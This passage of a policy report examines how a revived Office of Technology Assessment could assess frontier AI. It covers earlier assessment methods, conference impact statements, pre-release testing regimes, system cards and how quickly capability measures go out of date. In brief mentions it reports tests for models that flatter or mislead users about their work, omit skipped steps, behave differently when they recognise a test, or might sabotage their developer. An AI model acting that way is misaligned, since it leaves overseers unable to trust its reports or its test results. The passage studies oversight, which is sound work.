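A ministry, an assessment office or a department inside a company usually organizes this work. The organizer tries to get developers to consider social effects alongside cost and performance while they can still easily change the design, rather than setting a goal such as cutting pollution. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) identifies three broad strategies. A government can set a standard that existing products cannot meet ("technology forcing"), or protect a small market where people try out a new technology and report problems ("strategic niche management"). Developers and other interested groups can also set up regular places to meet.

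The best evidence that such assessment changed a research decision comes from a Dutch programme on sustainable technology that began in 1993. One of its projects looked for protein foods that could replace meat. Representatives of companies, universities, supermarkets, consumers, environmental groups and ministries met three times. The meetings showed that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and they redirected their research. Several of the companies and universities then started new research programmes.

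That was a real change, but a food company would probably have learned eventually that taste matters to customers. According to Schot, the participants never discussed people's values about food, and nobody continued the process once the new research was under way. Most of the programme's other projects left out users and citizens altogether, partly because its managers felt they needed concrete technical options to attract businesses.

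Schot also describes a project by the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (later the Rathenau Institute) that led some companies to consider environmental effects in their designs, though they mostly made small, easy changes. In a third case, a public debate about enlarging Rotterdam's harbour led the government to add several measures and studies to its plan, but 71% of the participants surveyed thought citizens had little influence on the outcome.

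These cases are weak evidence, because one of the method's inventors chose them and had nothing to compare them with. They also suggest that constructive assessment lasts only as long as some organization takes responsibility for it. After a 1992 evaluation recommended that the Dutch office concentrate on parliament and public debate, the office did much less constructive assessment.

### Real-time technology assessment

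Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed an American version. Their example was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, on which the federal government was spending more than $400 million a year. Under their plan, social scientists start when the research starts and do four things at once. They study how people responded to comparable technologies in the past. They map which laboratories are working on what. They follow public knowledge and attitudes through surveys and media coverage. They also assess possible effects, using forecasts, scenarios and discussions between researchers and members of the public.

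Guston and Sarewitz illustrate this with artificial zeolites, tiny crystals with pores that engineers might shape to trap particular pollutants. People worried about dirty air might welcome them until they learned that the crystals would float freely and everyone would breathe them in. An early survey could reveal that fear while the researchers could still choose a different design.

The proposal includes a test of its own effect. The social scientists write a scenario of the technology's effects, and researchers and lay people then discuss it and work out alternatives. The researchers record in interviews or diaries whether they later choose different questions or applications, and the social scientists see which scenario comes closest to what happens. This would be better evidence than Schot's cases, because somebody would have written down the expected outcome in advance. The test would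 still need similar laboratories without such discussions for comparison, since researchers change their plans for many reasons.

The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU) put the approach into practice. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for Award #0937591* (2012) lists its main elements as foresight, public engagement, and joint work between social scientists and engineers. Guston and Sarewitz wanted assessment to spread through society instead of centring on Congress, but they did not argue that Congress could do without an office of its own.

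### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who also worked at the Arizona centre, produced most of the evidence on whether such contact changes research. He had earlier spent nearly three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, then worked closely with three graduate engineers for 12 weeks. He tried only to make them aware of the choices they were making, but one altered several decisions as a result, according to a summary on the web page *nanotechnology and society*.

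Fisher then organized a larger project to find out whether this would happen elsewhere. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes how ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories in similar fields but different places, usually different countries. The students watched the researchers make decisions and regularly took them through a set of questions about what they were trying to do, what they could do differently and whom the work might affect. The researchers were free to ignore anything that came out of these conversations. Many at first denied that they made any choices. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." A researcher in the same study later said, "I guess this really is a decision!" after finishing the exercise.

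The project eventually covered 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. According to Fisher's final report to the National Science Foundation, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, researchers came to see their work differently in 28 of the 30 studies and adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research in 20. These counts are calculated from percentages in the report.

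The visiting social scientists could choose whether to use Fisher's questions to guide the conversations. They recorded adjustments in 20 of the 22 studies where they used the questions, and in none of the eight where they didn't. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the questions may not have caused it. A visitor who got on well with the researchers would have found it easier to keep asking questions, and those researchers may have been readier to change something anyway. The visitors also recorded the outcomes themselves.

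Some of the changes had little to do with society. One laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process, and another found a new approach to an experiment that had failed. Fisher counts these improvements as a benefit, and they probably help persuade laboratories to take part. But his report does not separate the adjustments researchers made for social reasons from those that only made their work more efficient.

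Twelve weeks is short enough to fit into the development of an AI model. A social scientist working inside a developer could also see a system that no parliamentary office has seen. But the developer would probably require a confidentiality agreement, so the social scientist might improve the company's decisions without being able to tell a legislature anything about them.

### Impact statements at AI conferences

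AI researchers have mostly tried a less demanding method, asking researchers to describe the consequences of their own work. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", both good and bad. The conference would not reject a paper for a weak statement alone, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

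Most authors wrote very little. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers and found a median length of 138 words. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The share was 25% for papers on theory and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. On average, a statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author who mentions a medical use probably means it as a benefit without saying so. They also cite a survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.

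*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) exam
ined 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted the effects described in them by subject.

| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
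| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, mainly misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency and robustness are largely technical qualities, and authors often did not explain how they would affect anyone. Jobs and misinformation, which dominate the present debate about AI, ranked near the bottom. This failure is less serious than it looks, because many of the papers dealt with narrow mathematical problems. Some authors were quite specific. One team noted that its algorithm for planning the work of community health workers might encourage health services to replace the workers' visits with automated calls and texts.

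NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year and introduced a checklist. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook still tells authors to consider possible harm, and the conference's code of ethics asks them to communicate "known or anticipated consequences". But any discussion of harm now has to fit within the page limit, which did not apply to the 2020 statements. The NeurIPS (2026) formatting instructions tell authors to answer each checklist question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a sentence or two of justification. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist, but a "no" is generally not a reason for rejection, so authors have to answer but have little reason to think for long about their answers.

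These requirements come late, because by the time a paper reaches reviewers, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested whether criticism at that stage changes the research. They used another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, because it publishes reviews even for rejected papers. They found 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that a reviewer had flagged on ethical grounds and that later appeared in a new version.

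The authors changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of these papers, and in 153 they mainly changed how they described the work. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 papers (17%), for example by adding safety tests, getting consent from participants or limiting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

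The 17% only roughly measures the effect of the flags. Some authors would have made the same changes anyway, and the study could not count any projects abandoned because of a flag. Many flags also concerned the conduct of the research, such as the use of personal data, rather than its eventual effects on society. Still, flagging would look like an effective way to steer research only if a very large number of projects had been abandoned.

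### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review assesses projects before the research starts. *ESR* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review became part of an AI grant programme at the university. Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty members from different disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes, and the programme releases the money only when the review is complete. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and the possible misuse of results.

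The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58%) felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to use it again. With so few answers, the true share influenced could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The 58% is not comparable with the 17% from the conference study, because Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers, whereas the Stanford researchers were describing their own behaviour to colleagues. But their willingness to use the review again is encouraging, because it suggests they did not find the process pointless.

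Stanford's method depends on controlling research funding. Congress could attach a similar condition to federal research grants, but the condition would not apply to a frontier developer that raises its money from investors and customers.

### What AI developers have published

Much of the best-known work by frontier developers on social effects describes systems already in use. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which uses anonymized conversations with Claude to estimate what kinds of work people use it for. In the first report, people handed the task to Claude in 43% of cases and worked on it with Claude in 57%. OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025 and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

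OpenAI also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, published in March 2025. The people who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier. But the researchers had randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people spoke or typed, not the amount of use, so they could not tell whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more. All three studies are useful for assessing the next system, which will probably have many of the same users, but none includes a prediction of what that system would change.

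Developers' statements about expected effects are more varied. An early example is the impact statement in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. At 4,337 words, it was the longest at NeurIPS in 2020. OpenAI first published the paper shortly before it offered the model to outside customers. The statement had no section on employment, but Ashurst and colleagues note that it covered misuse, fairness and energy in detail, and that some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

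When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, together with a social media app, it published a list of the risks it expected, including misleading videos, the use of people's faces without permission, compulsive scrolling and isolation. OpenAI required consent before users could put a living person in a video but allowed historical figures. Within weeks, users had made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI blocked them at his estate's request. The company had foreseen this type of harm but overlooked some of the people it would affect.

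In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He repeated the warning about jobs in an essay in January 2026. His forecast was about future AI systems in general, not a particular release. Unlike many of OTA's statements about employment, it includes figures and a time frame, so people will be able to check it. But he did little to explain how he arrived at the figures.

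A closer equivalent to an OTA report is a book-length study of AI assistants that Google DeepMind published with outside academics in April 2024. It considered how assistants that act on a person's behalf might affect trust, relationships, work and access to opportunities, before such products were common. Because the study covered a type of system instead of one product, the company could publish it without revealing its next release.

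### Unforeseen uses, routine answers and bad news

Many AI researchers doubt that they can foresee what other people will do with their work. In 27 of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, researchers argued that their theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. But in 30 others, researchers described possible or indirect consequences of work that was also theoretical, so researchers can sometimes anticipate possible consequences even when their work is theoretical.

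Guston and Sarewitz reply that good decisions do not require accurate predictions. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and evacuation plans still reduce the damage. Guston and Sarewitz recommend small steps, close monitoring and frequent correction. Their argument is persuasive for a technology that spreads slowly, but less so for an AI model that a company offers to hundreds of millions of people on one day. It is least persuasive for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot take those files back.

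There is more evidence for the complaint that statements become routine. Some NeurIPS authors copied the conference's suggested wording that their work had no "foreseeable societal consequence". Ashurst and colleagues answer that one year was too short for a fair trial, especially since the conference had given authors little guidance and few reasons to make an effort. That is true, but authors have to do even less for the checklist that followed. Stanford's panel and Fisher's visitors suggest that it is better to have another person read or listen to the reply and ask a further question. Nishi and colleagues propose something similar for conferences, with a review before researchers have finished their experiments and a duty to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

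Neither remedy would stop a company from leaving out bad news. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors may focus on minor risks or on risks that do not threaten their employer. About a third of the 2020 papers had authors from both universities and industry. Disclosure can also weaken over time. OpenAI discussed energy use in the GPT-3 statement, but by 2025 GAO found that developers generally did not report the details.

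Amodei's warning about jobs shows that a company will sometimes publish alarming forecasts. But investors and customers can also read a claim that AI will soon do the work of half of all junior office staff as a sign of how powerful the product will be. A more convincing test would be a forecast that could cost the company sales, for example that its assistant will make some users dependent on it. If outsiders set the questions in advance and asked every developer the same ones, omissions would be easier to notice, because a company would have to leave a question blank in public.

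## What assessors could see before an AI system is released

An outside assessor has to see some of the evidence behind a developer's forecast to check it. The 1972 Act gave OTA two ways to get evidence that nobody had volunteered, but barred it from producing its own in a laboratory.

### OTA's legal powers and private evidence

The U.S. Congress required executive agencies, but not companies, to give OTA information. A revived OTA therefore could not use this requirement to question an AI developer, but it could obtain what the developer had already told the government. If OTA asked, the Commerce Department would have to share results from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. This is probably the quickest way for Congress to get test results on an unreleased system, because it would need money for OTA but no new law.

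However, developers choose whether to let CAISI test their models, and a company that expected its test results to reach congressional staff might show CAISI less. The Commerce Department might also resist sharing the results, citing the federal law that makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets. That law exempts disclosures that another law authorizes, so OTA would have a good answer, but the argument could easily last longer than the few weeks available for testing.

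The Board's subpoena power extends to companies. The Board could summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand "books, papers, and documents", and the wording does not limit this to government bodies. Documents can reveal things that tests of a model cannot. In September 2026 The New York Times reported, partly from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about security months before the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball summarizes the story in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A subpoena could have produced those emails.

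Still, the Board would need to know what to ask for, and the Act sets no penalty for refusing. The Act also mentions papers but not machines, so a company could argue that it had to hand over its test results but did not have to let anyone use the model. A subpoena could also lose OTA some goodwill. Company employees sat on its panels and reviewed its drafts, and fewer would volunteer if the Board were in court against their employer.

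Congress ordered only that OTA "shall not, itself, operate" laboratories, and let it contract with any agency, company or university. A revived OTA could therefore pay an independent group to test an AI model. Repealing the ban would add little, because an office with its own laboratory would still need the developer's permission to use an unreleased model.

### Who examines frontier systems before release

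As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before its release. Several governments have other kinds of arrangements.

| Body or rule | Basis | What it provides | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Voluntary agreements | Government tests, mainly of security risks | None |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements | Government tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | None |
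| AI Act, European Union | Law | Developers' own risk assessments, which officials can check | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53, California | State law | Developers' own published risk assessments | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Internal controls and outside auditors | None |

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, less than half of OTA's last full budget even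 before adjusting for inflation.

Earlier that month, President Trump had asked developers, in an executive order on frontier models, to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

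In August the White House settled how the testing would work. The tests cover models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders could not tell what counted as a bad result. A revived OTA could have asked for the document because the executive branch produced it.

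Thirty days is a reasonable time to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, since testers can see fairly quickly whether it succeeded. It is far too short to study how the model would affect employment, unless assessors had done most of the work beforehand.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, much larger than CAISI's. The government created it in 2023, and by late 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It has also gone further than most testing bodies in studying effects on people. In one experiment, its researchers and academic colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how much the participants' opinions changed. OTA would have found such results very useful. But the models in the experiment already existed, and opinions measured after a short conversation are only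 indirect evidence of effects on an election.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission can demand documents, require access to a model and appoint experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

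Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It requires them to analyse four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It also gives examples of other risks they should consider, including those to economic security and democratic processes and those from the concentration of power. No other rule in the table comes as close to the questions OTA asked. But the developer is the first to judge whether such a risk deserves serious study, and its full report goes to the Commission's AI Office, not to a parliament.

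California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a large developer releases such a model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which most pre-deployment rules do not cover. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

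SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as a cyberattack or help with making a weapon. An AI system that gradually eliminated 100,000 office jobs would not count. The definition suits a law about disasters, but a legislature cannot rely on the resulting reports to learn about slower changes.

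### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. They also promised to hire independent auditors and to have an independent committee of each company's board review progress.

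President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The voluntary approach was deliberate, and at an event the same day the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

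The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. But the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

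The auditors' task is also narrow. They will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That would be a useful check on a model that might hack into other companies. But an AI system that replaces junior clerks, or a companion chatbot that people find hard to give up, may be working as intended. Even an excellent audit under the accord could therefore leave out most of what a technology assessment is meant to cover.

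The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require some of these practices. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Larger developers would face stricter requirements, including model cards, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

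The sponsors took the FRONTIER Act from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to Roll Call, that draft also had provisions for monitoring AI's effects on the workforce. Ripon Advance's list of the FRONTIER Act's requirements does not mention the workforce, so the sponsors seem to have left out the part closest to technology assessment. They may have had good tactical reasons, since a bill about catastrophes is easier to explain and probably has fewer opponents.

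Even so, the bill has made slow progress. In late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the impasse to a lack of consensus in Congress and Trump's opposition to regulation. The FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

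### What a system card leaves out

Most of what the public learns about a new model's risks comes from its system card, the document in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a good example because we can now compare it with what happened afterwards. About 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI gave nearly all of them the new model within days.

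OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 would refuse dangerous requests, and whether users could get around those refusals. It measured how often the model flattered users, invented facts or misled people about what it had done. Other tests covered medical questions, social stereotypes and performance in different languages. OpenAI also examined whether GPT-5 could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or speed up AI research. More than 400 outside testers took part.

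This was serious work, and an assessor would want all of it. But the card had no section on employment, the concentration of economic power, or effects on institutions such as courts and schools, each of which OTA would have given at least a chapter.

OpenAI published some of its evidence about jobs in its launch announcement, where it reported that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and sales. An economist would start from this sort of evidence. OpenAI presented it as a reason to use the product and did not discuss what might happen to people in those occupations.

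Some of the tests in the card could also have prompted a study of consequences. OpenAI reported that the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than its predecessor. Courts had already received many filings that cited cases invented by AI. A more accurate model should reduce the problem if lawyers check its work as carefully as before. If they check less because they trust it more, the remaining errors may be harder to catch. OpenAI could not have learned how carefully lawyers would check by testing the model, but OTA could have interviewed lawyers and judges about how they used earlier models.

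OpenAI wrote in the card that it was working on ways to measure emotional dependence. The subject became urgent within a day of GPT-5's release, because OpenAI had removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers. An assessor could probably have anticipated this without access to GPT-5, by interviewing people who used GPT-4o every day.

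In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, but those tests would measure how a model responds to someone who seems too attached to it, not how many people will become attached.

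Tests of how a model behaves on work tasks could also help an assessor indirectly. Suppose testers found that a model often failed to mention steps it had skipped. An employer would have to pay someone to catch these omissions, which would affect how many junior jobs the model could replace. However, models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

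Not all these gaps are the developers' fault. A company that tests its own product has no special knowledge of courts or labour markets, and few people would trust its account of its own market power. It would be better for the developer to supply the facts that only it has, such as results from trial customers and the price it expects to charge, and for someone else to write the assessment.

### Ways to give assessors access

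The simplest way to share such facts is a confidential briefing. A month or two before release, a developer could tell an office's staff what the model can do, when it will go on sale and roughly what it will cost. This would take a few hours and require no new law. But the company would choose what to show, and the staff could not check it. A briefing can also limit what assessors write later, because if they learned the same fact from a customer, they might have to prove that the customer was their source.

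Briefings also create a risk of insider trading. News of a powerful new model can move share prices, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. The STOCK Act of 2012 already forbids members of Congress and their staff from trading on information they get through their jobs. An office that receives these briefings should also keep a record of who attended.

A second method is to let assessors read unpublished results in a secure room. In 2016 Germany's economy ministry opened such a room for members of the Bundestag to read drafts of a trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. They could take notes but not make copies, and could not discuss the details in public. Many complained that they could do little with what they had read. That spring Greenpeace published a large part of the leaked text.

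The US Census Bureau runs a better version for researchers who need confidential records about companies. The researchers work in secure centres, swear to protect the data and face prison if they disclose it. The Bureau, not the companies, decides what they can publish, and its officials first check that nobody could identify a particular company from the conclusions. Anonymity would be harder to protect with frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a reader could often guess which one a result came from.

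METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5 before its release and received sensitive information from OpenAI about how the company had trained it. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public report. To its credit, METR disclosed this condition, but readers still cannot know whether it would have written something different without it. An office working for a legislature should not accept such a condition, even if refusing means it sees less.

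Staff on loan from another organization could learn more than occasional visitors. The 1972 Act allowed executive agencies to lend employees to OTA, so CAISI could have lent some of its testers to a revived OTA. They would know what the results meant and which tests had gone badly. Staff borrowed from the developers would know even more, but they would have the same conflicts of interest that affect advisory panels.

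An office could instead send its own people into the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and moves them to another site after several years so they do not become too close to the people they inspect. The commission can shut a plant down. Assessors without that power would depend on the company's cooperation, and the company would probably ask them to leave, or give them less to do, after an unwelcome report.

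The last method is to publish a report with a restricted annex. The 1972 Act suits this well, because it entitled committees to see OTA's assessments even when the Board withheld material from the public. OTA did something similar with its report on missile defense. It gave Congress a classified version in 1987 and, after a long security review, released a public version in 1988 without several chapters on how an enemy might attack the system. The public version still included OTA's warning about the software, which was probably the report's most important finding.

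This precedent is encouraging, but the delay would be a serious problem for AI. A review lasting most of a year could easily outlast the period between a model's first tests and its release. The office would need a fixed time limit, perhaps two weeks, after which it could publish anything the company had not specifically challenged.

Under a useful rule in SB 53, a company may remove from its public documents trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Somebody independent should also read the full version. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report, with some passages removed, on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. It let METR see a fuller text and publish its own review. Congress could ask an assessment office to review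 every large developer's reports in the same way.

Secure reading combined with a restricted annex looks like the best of these methods for a legislature. Assessors could check what a company told them, and the public would still get most of the report. Briefings are also worth having, mainly so that assessors know which documents to ask for.

### How much should stay secret

People demand secrecy for two different reasons. One is that some information is dangerous in itself, such as instructions a model gave for making a weapon, or a way around the model's safeguards. An assessment office should keep such information secret for as long as it remains dangerous. It would seldom need these details anyway, because a committee can decide what to do about a weakness without knowing how to exploit it.

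Other information is only commercially sensitive, and an assessment of social effects would need a lot of it. A competitor would like to know a model's price and release date in advance, but both become public on release. Trial customers' results stay sensitive for somewhat longer. So Congress could end the confidentiality of an annex's commercial parts at a set time, for example six months after release, unless the company persuaded the office that disclosure would still do real harm. The public could then check whether the assessors had reported the evidence fairly, and compare their forecasts with what happened.

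Developers would object that rivals, including Chinese ones, could learn from the annex even after six months. That is a reasonable objection to publishing how a company trained its model, but a much weaker one to publishing an estimate of how many customers plan to cut their staff.

Part of the argument for openness is that it makes people more likely to believe the results. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith". The same applies to assessments of AI. OTA's defenders could answer the Pentagon's attack on the missile defense paper partly because anyone could read the paper. If its main evidence had been in a restricted annex, the dispute would have come down to whether people trusted OTA or the Pentagon.

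Secrecy also limits what members of Congress can do with a report. A member who had read in a secret annex that a model would probably eliminate many jobs in the district could not tell voters why a bill to help them was urgent. Other members would have to take the member's word or find time to read the annex themselves. An assessment office should therefore put its main conclusions in the public version, even if it has to make them less precise. For example, it could write that between a tenth and a third of trial customers plan to hire fewer juniors, which would be enough for a debate without revealing who the customers were.

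## Keeping an assessment current while AI changes

An office with access to a developer's unpublished results would still have to report on them before they went out of date. OTA often struggled to finish its reports in time for a vote, which was an easier deadline.

### The complaint that OTA was too slow

The Congressional Research Service quotes a judgment that slowness was "probably the most frequent criticism of OTA", from supporters and detractors alike. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who had chaired the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". He granted that a late report might have some intellectual value but said it did not help Congress, which was paying for it. At a Georgetown Law workshop in 2018, several participants attributed the slowness to OTA's thoroughness and its peer review, which could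 delay publication by 18 months or more.

One reply is that committees did not have to wait for the report. While a study was under way, OTA's staff testified, gave briefings and wrote background papers and technical memoranda. This help could be very good, because a team that has worked on a subject for a year knows much of what it will publish. But committees got it before the reviewers had finished, and Ashton Carter's missile defense paper showed how much trouble an interim document can cause if it contains a contentious finding.

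Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, offered another defense in 2006, saying that many of OTA's reports were "still useful today". That was probably true, but it does not answer Walker, who was talking about votes that had already taken place. A better answer is that Congress takes years over most legislation, so a report that misses one bill is often in time for the next. For example, OTA reviewed polygraph tests in 1983, and Congress restricted them in 1988.

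Early in OTA's history, some critics complained that it produced too many short analyses. Later, others complained that it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed.

An OTA report that came out too late for a vote usually still described the technology correctly. For example, office computers in 1989 were much like those OTA had studied for *The Electronic Supervisor*. But a report on frontier AI could be out of date on the day it appears, even if Congress has not yet voted.

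### How fast measurements of AI go out of date

METR, the nonprofit that examined GPT-5 before its release, measures AI models by their "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

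At that rate, 18 months contain exactly five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The table gives the results for studies of three lengths, using METR's convention of 167 working hours in a month.

| Length of study | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 | 10-fold | about 270 hours (1.6 working months) |
| 18 months | 18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 | 32-fold | about 860 hours (5 working months) |
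| 24 months | 24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 | 100-fold | about 2,700 hours (16 working months) |

A full OTA assessment could take the whole 24 months. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and small differences in the doubling time would greatly change the total growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the same margin applied to the 3.6-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow between 67-fold and 170-fold over two years. The rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a slower doubling time of about 4.2 months, which would still mean about 50-fold growth over two years, though METR used different tasks at the two dates.

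Scores on a single test can change even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. An assessor who began a study in March could reasonably have written that frontier models could barely do this kind of reasoning, but by November that would have been badly wrong, with most of the study still to come.

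### Why a longer time horizon is not a larger social effect

A 100-fold increase in METR's time horizon would not mean 100 times as many lost jobs, and METR warns against such readings. METR's test tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in a day than to what an experienced employee could.

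The figure also depends heavily on the type of work. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. In the November update, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

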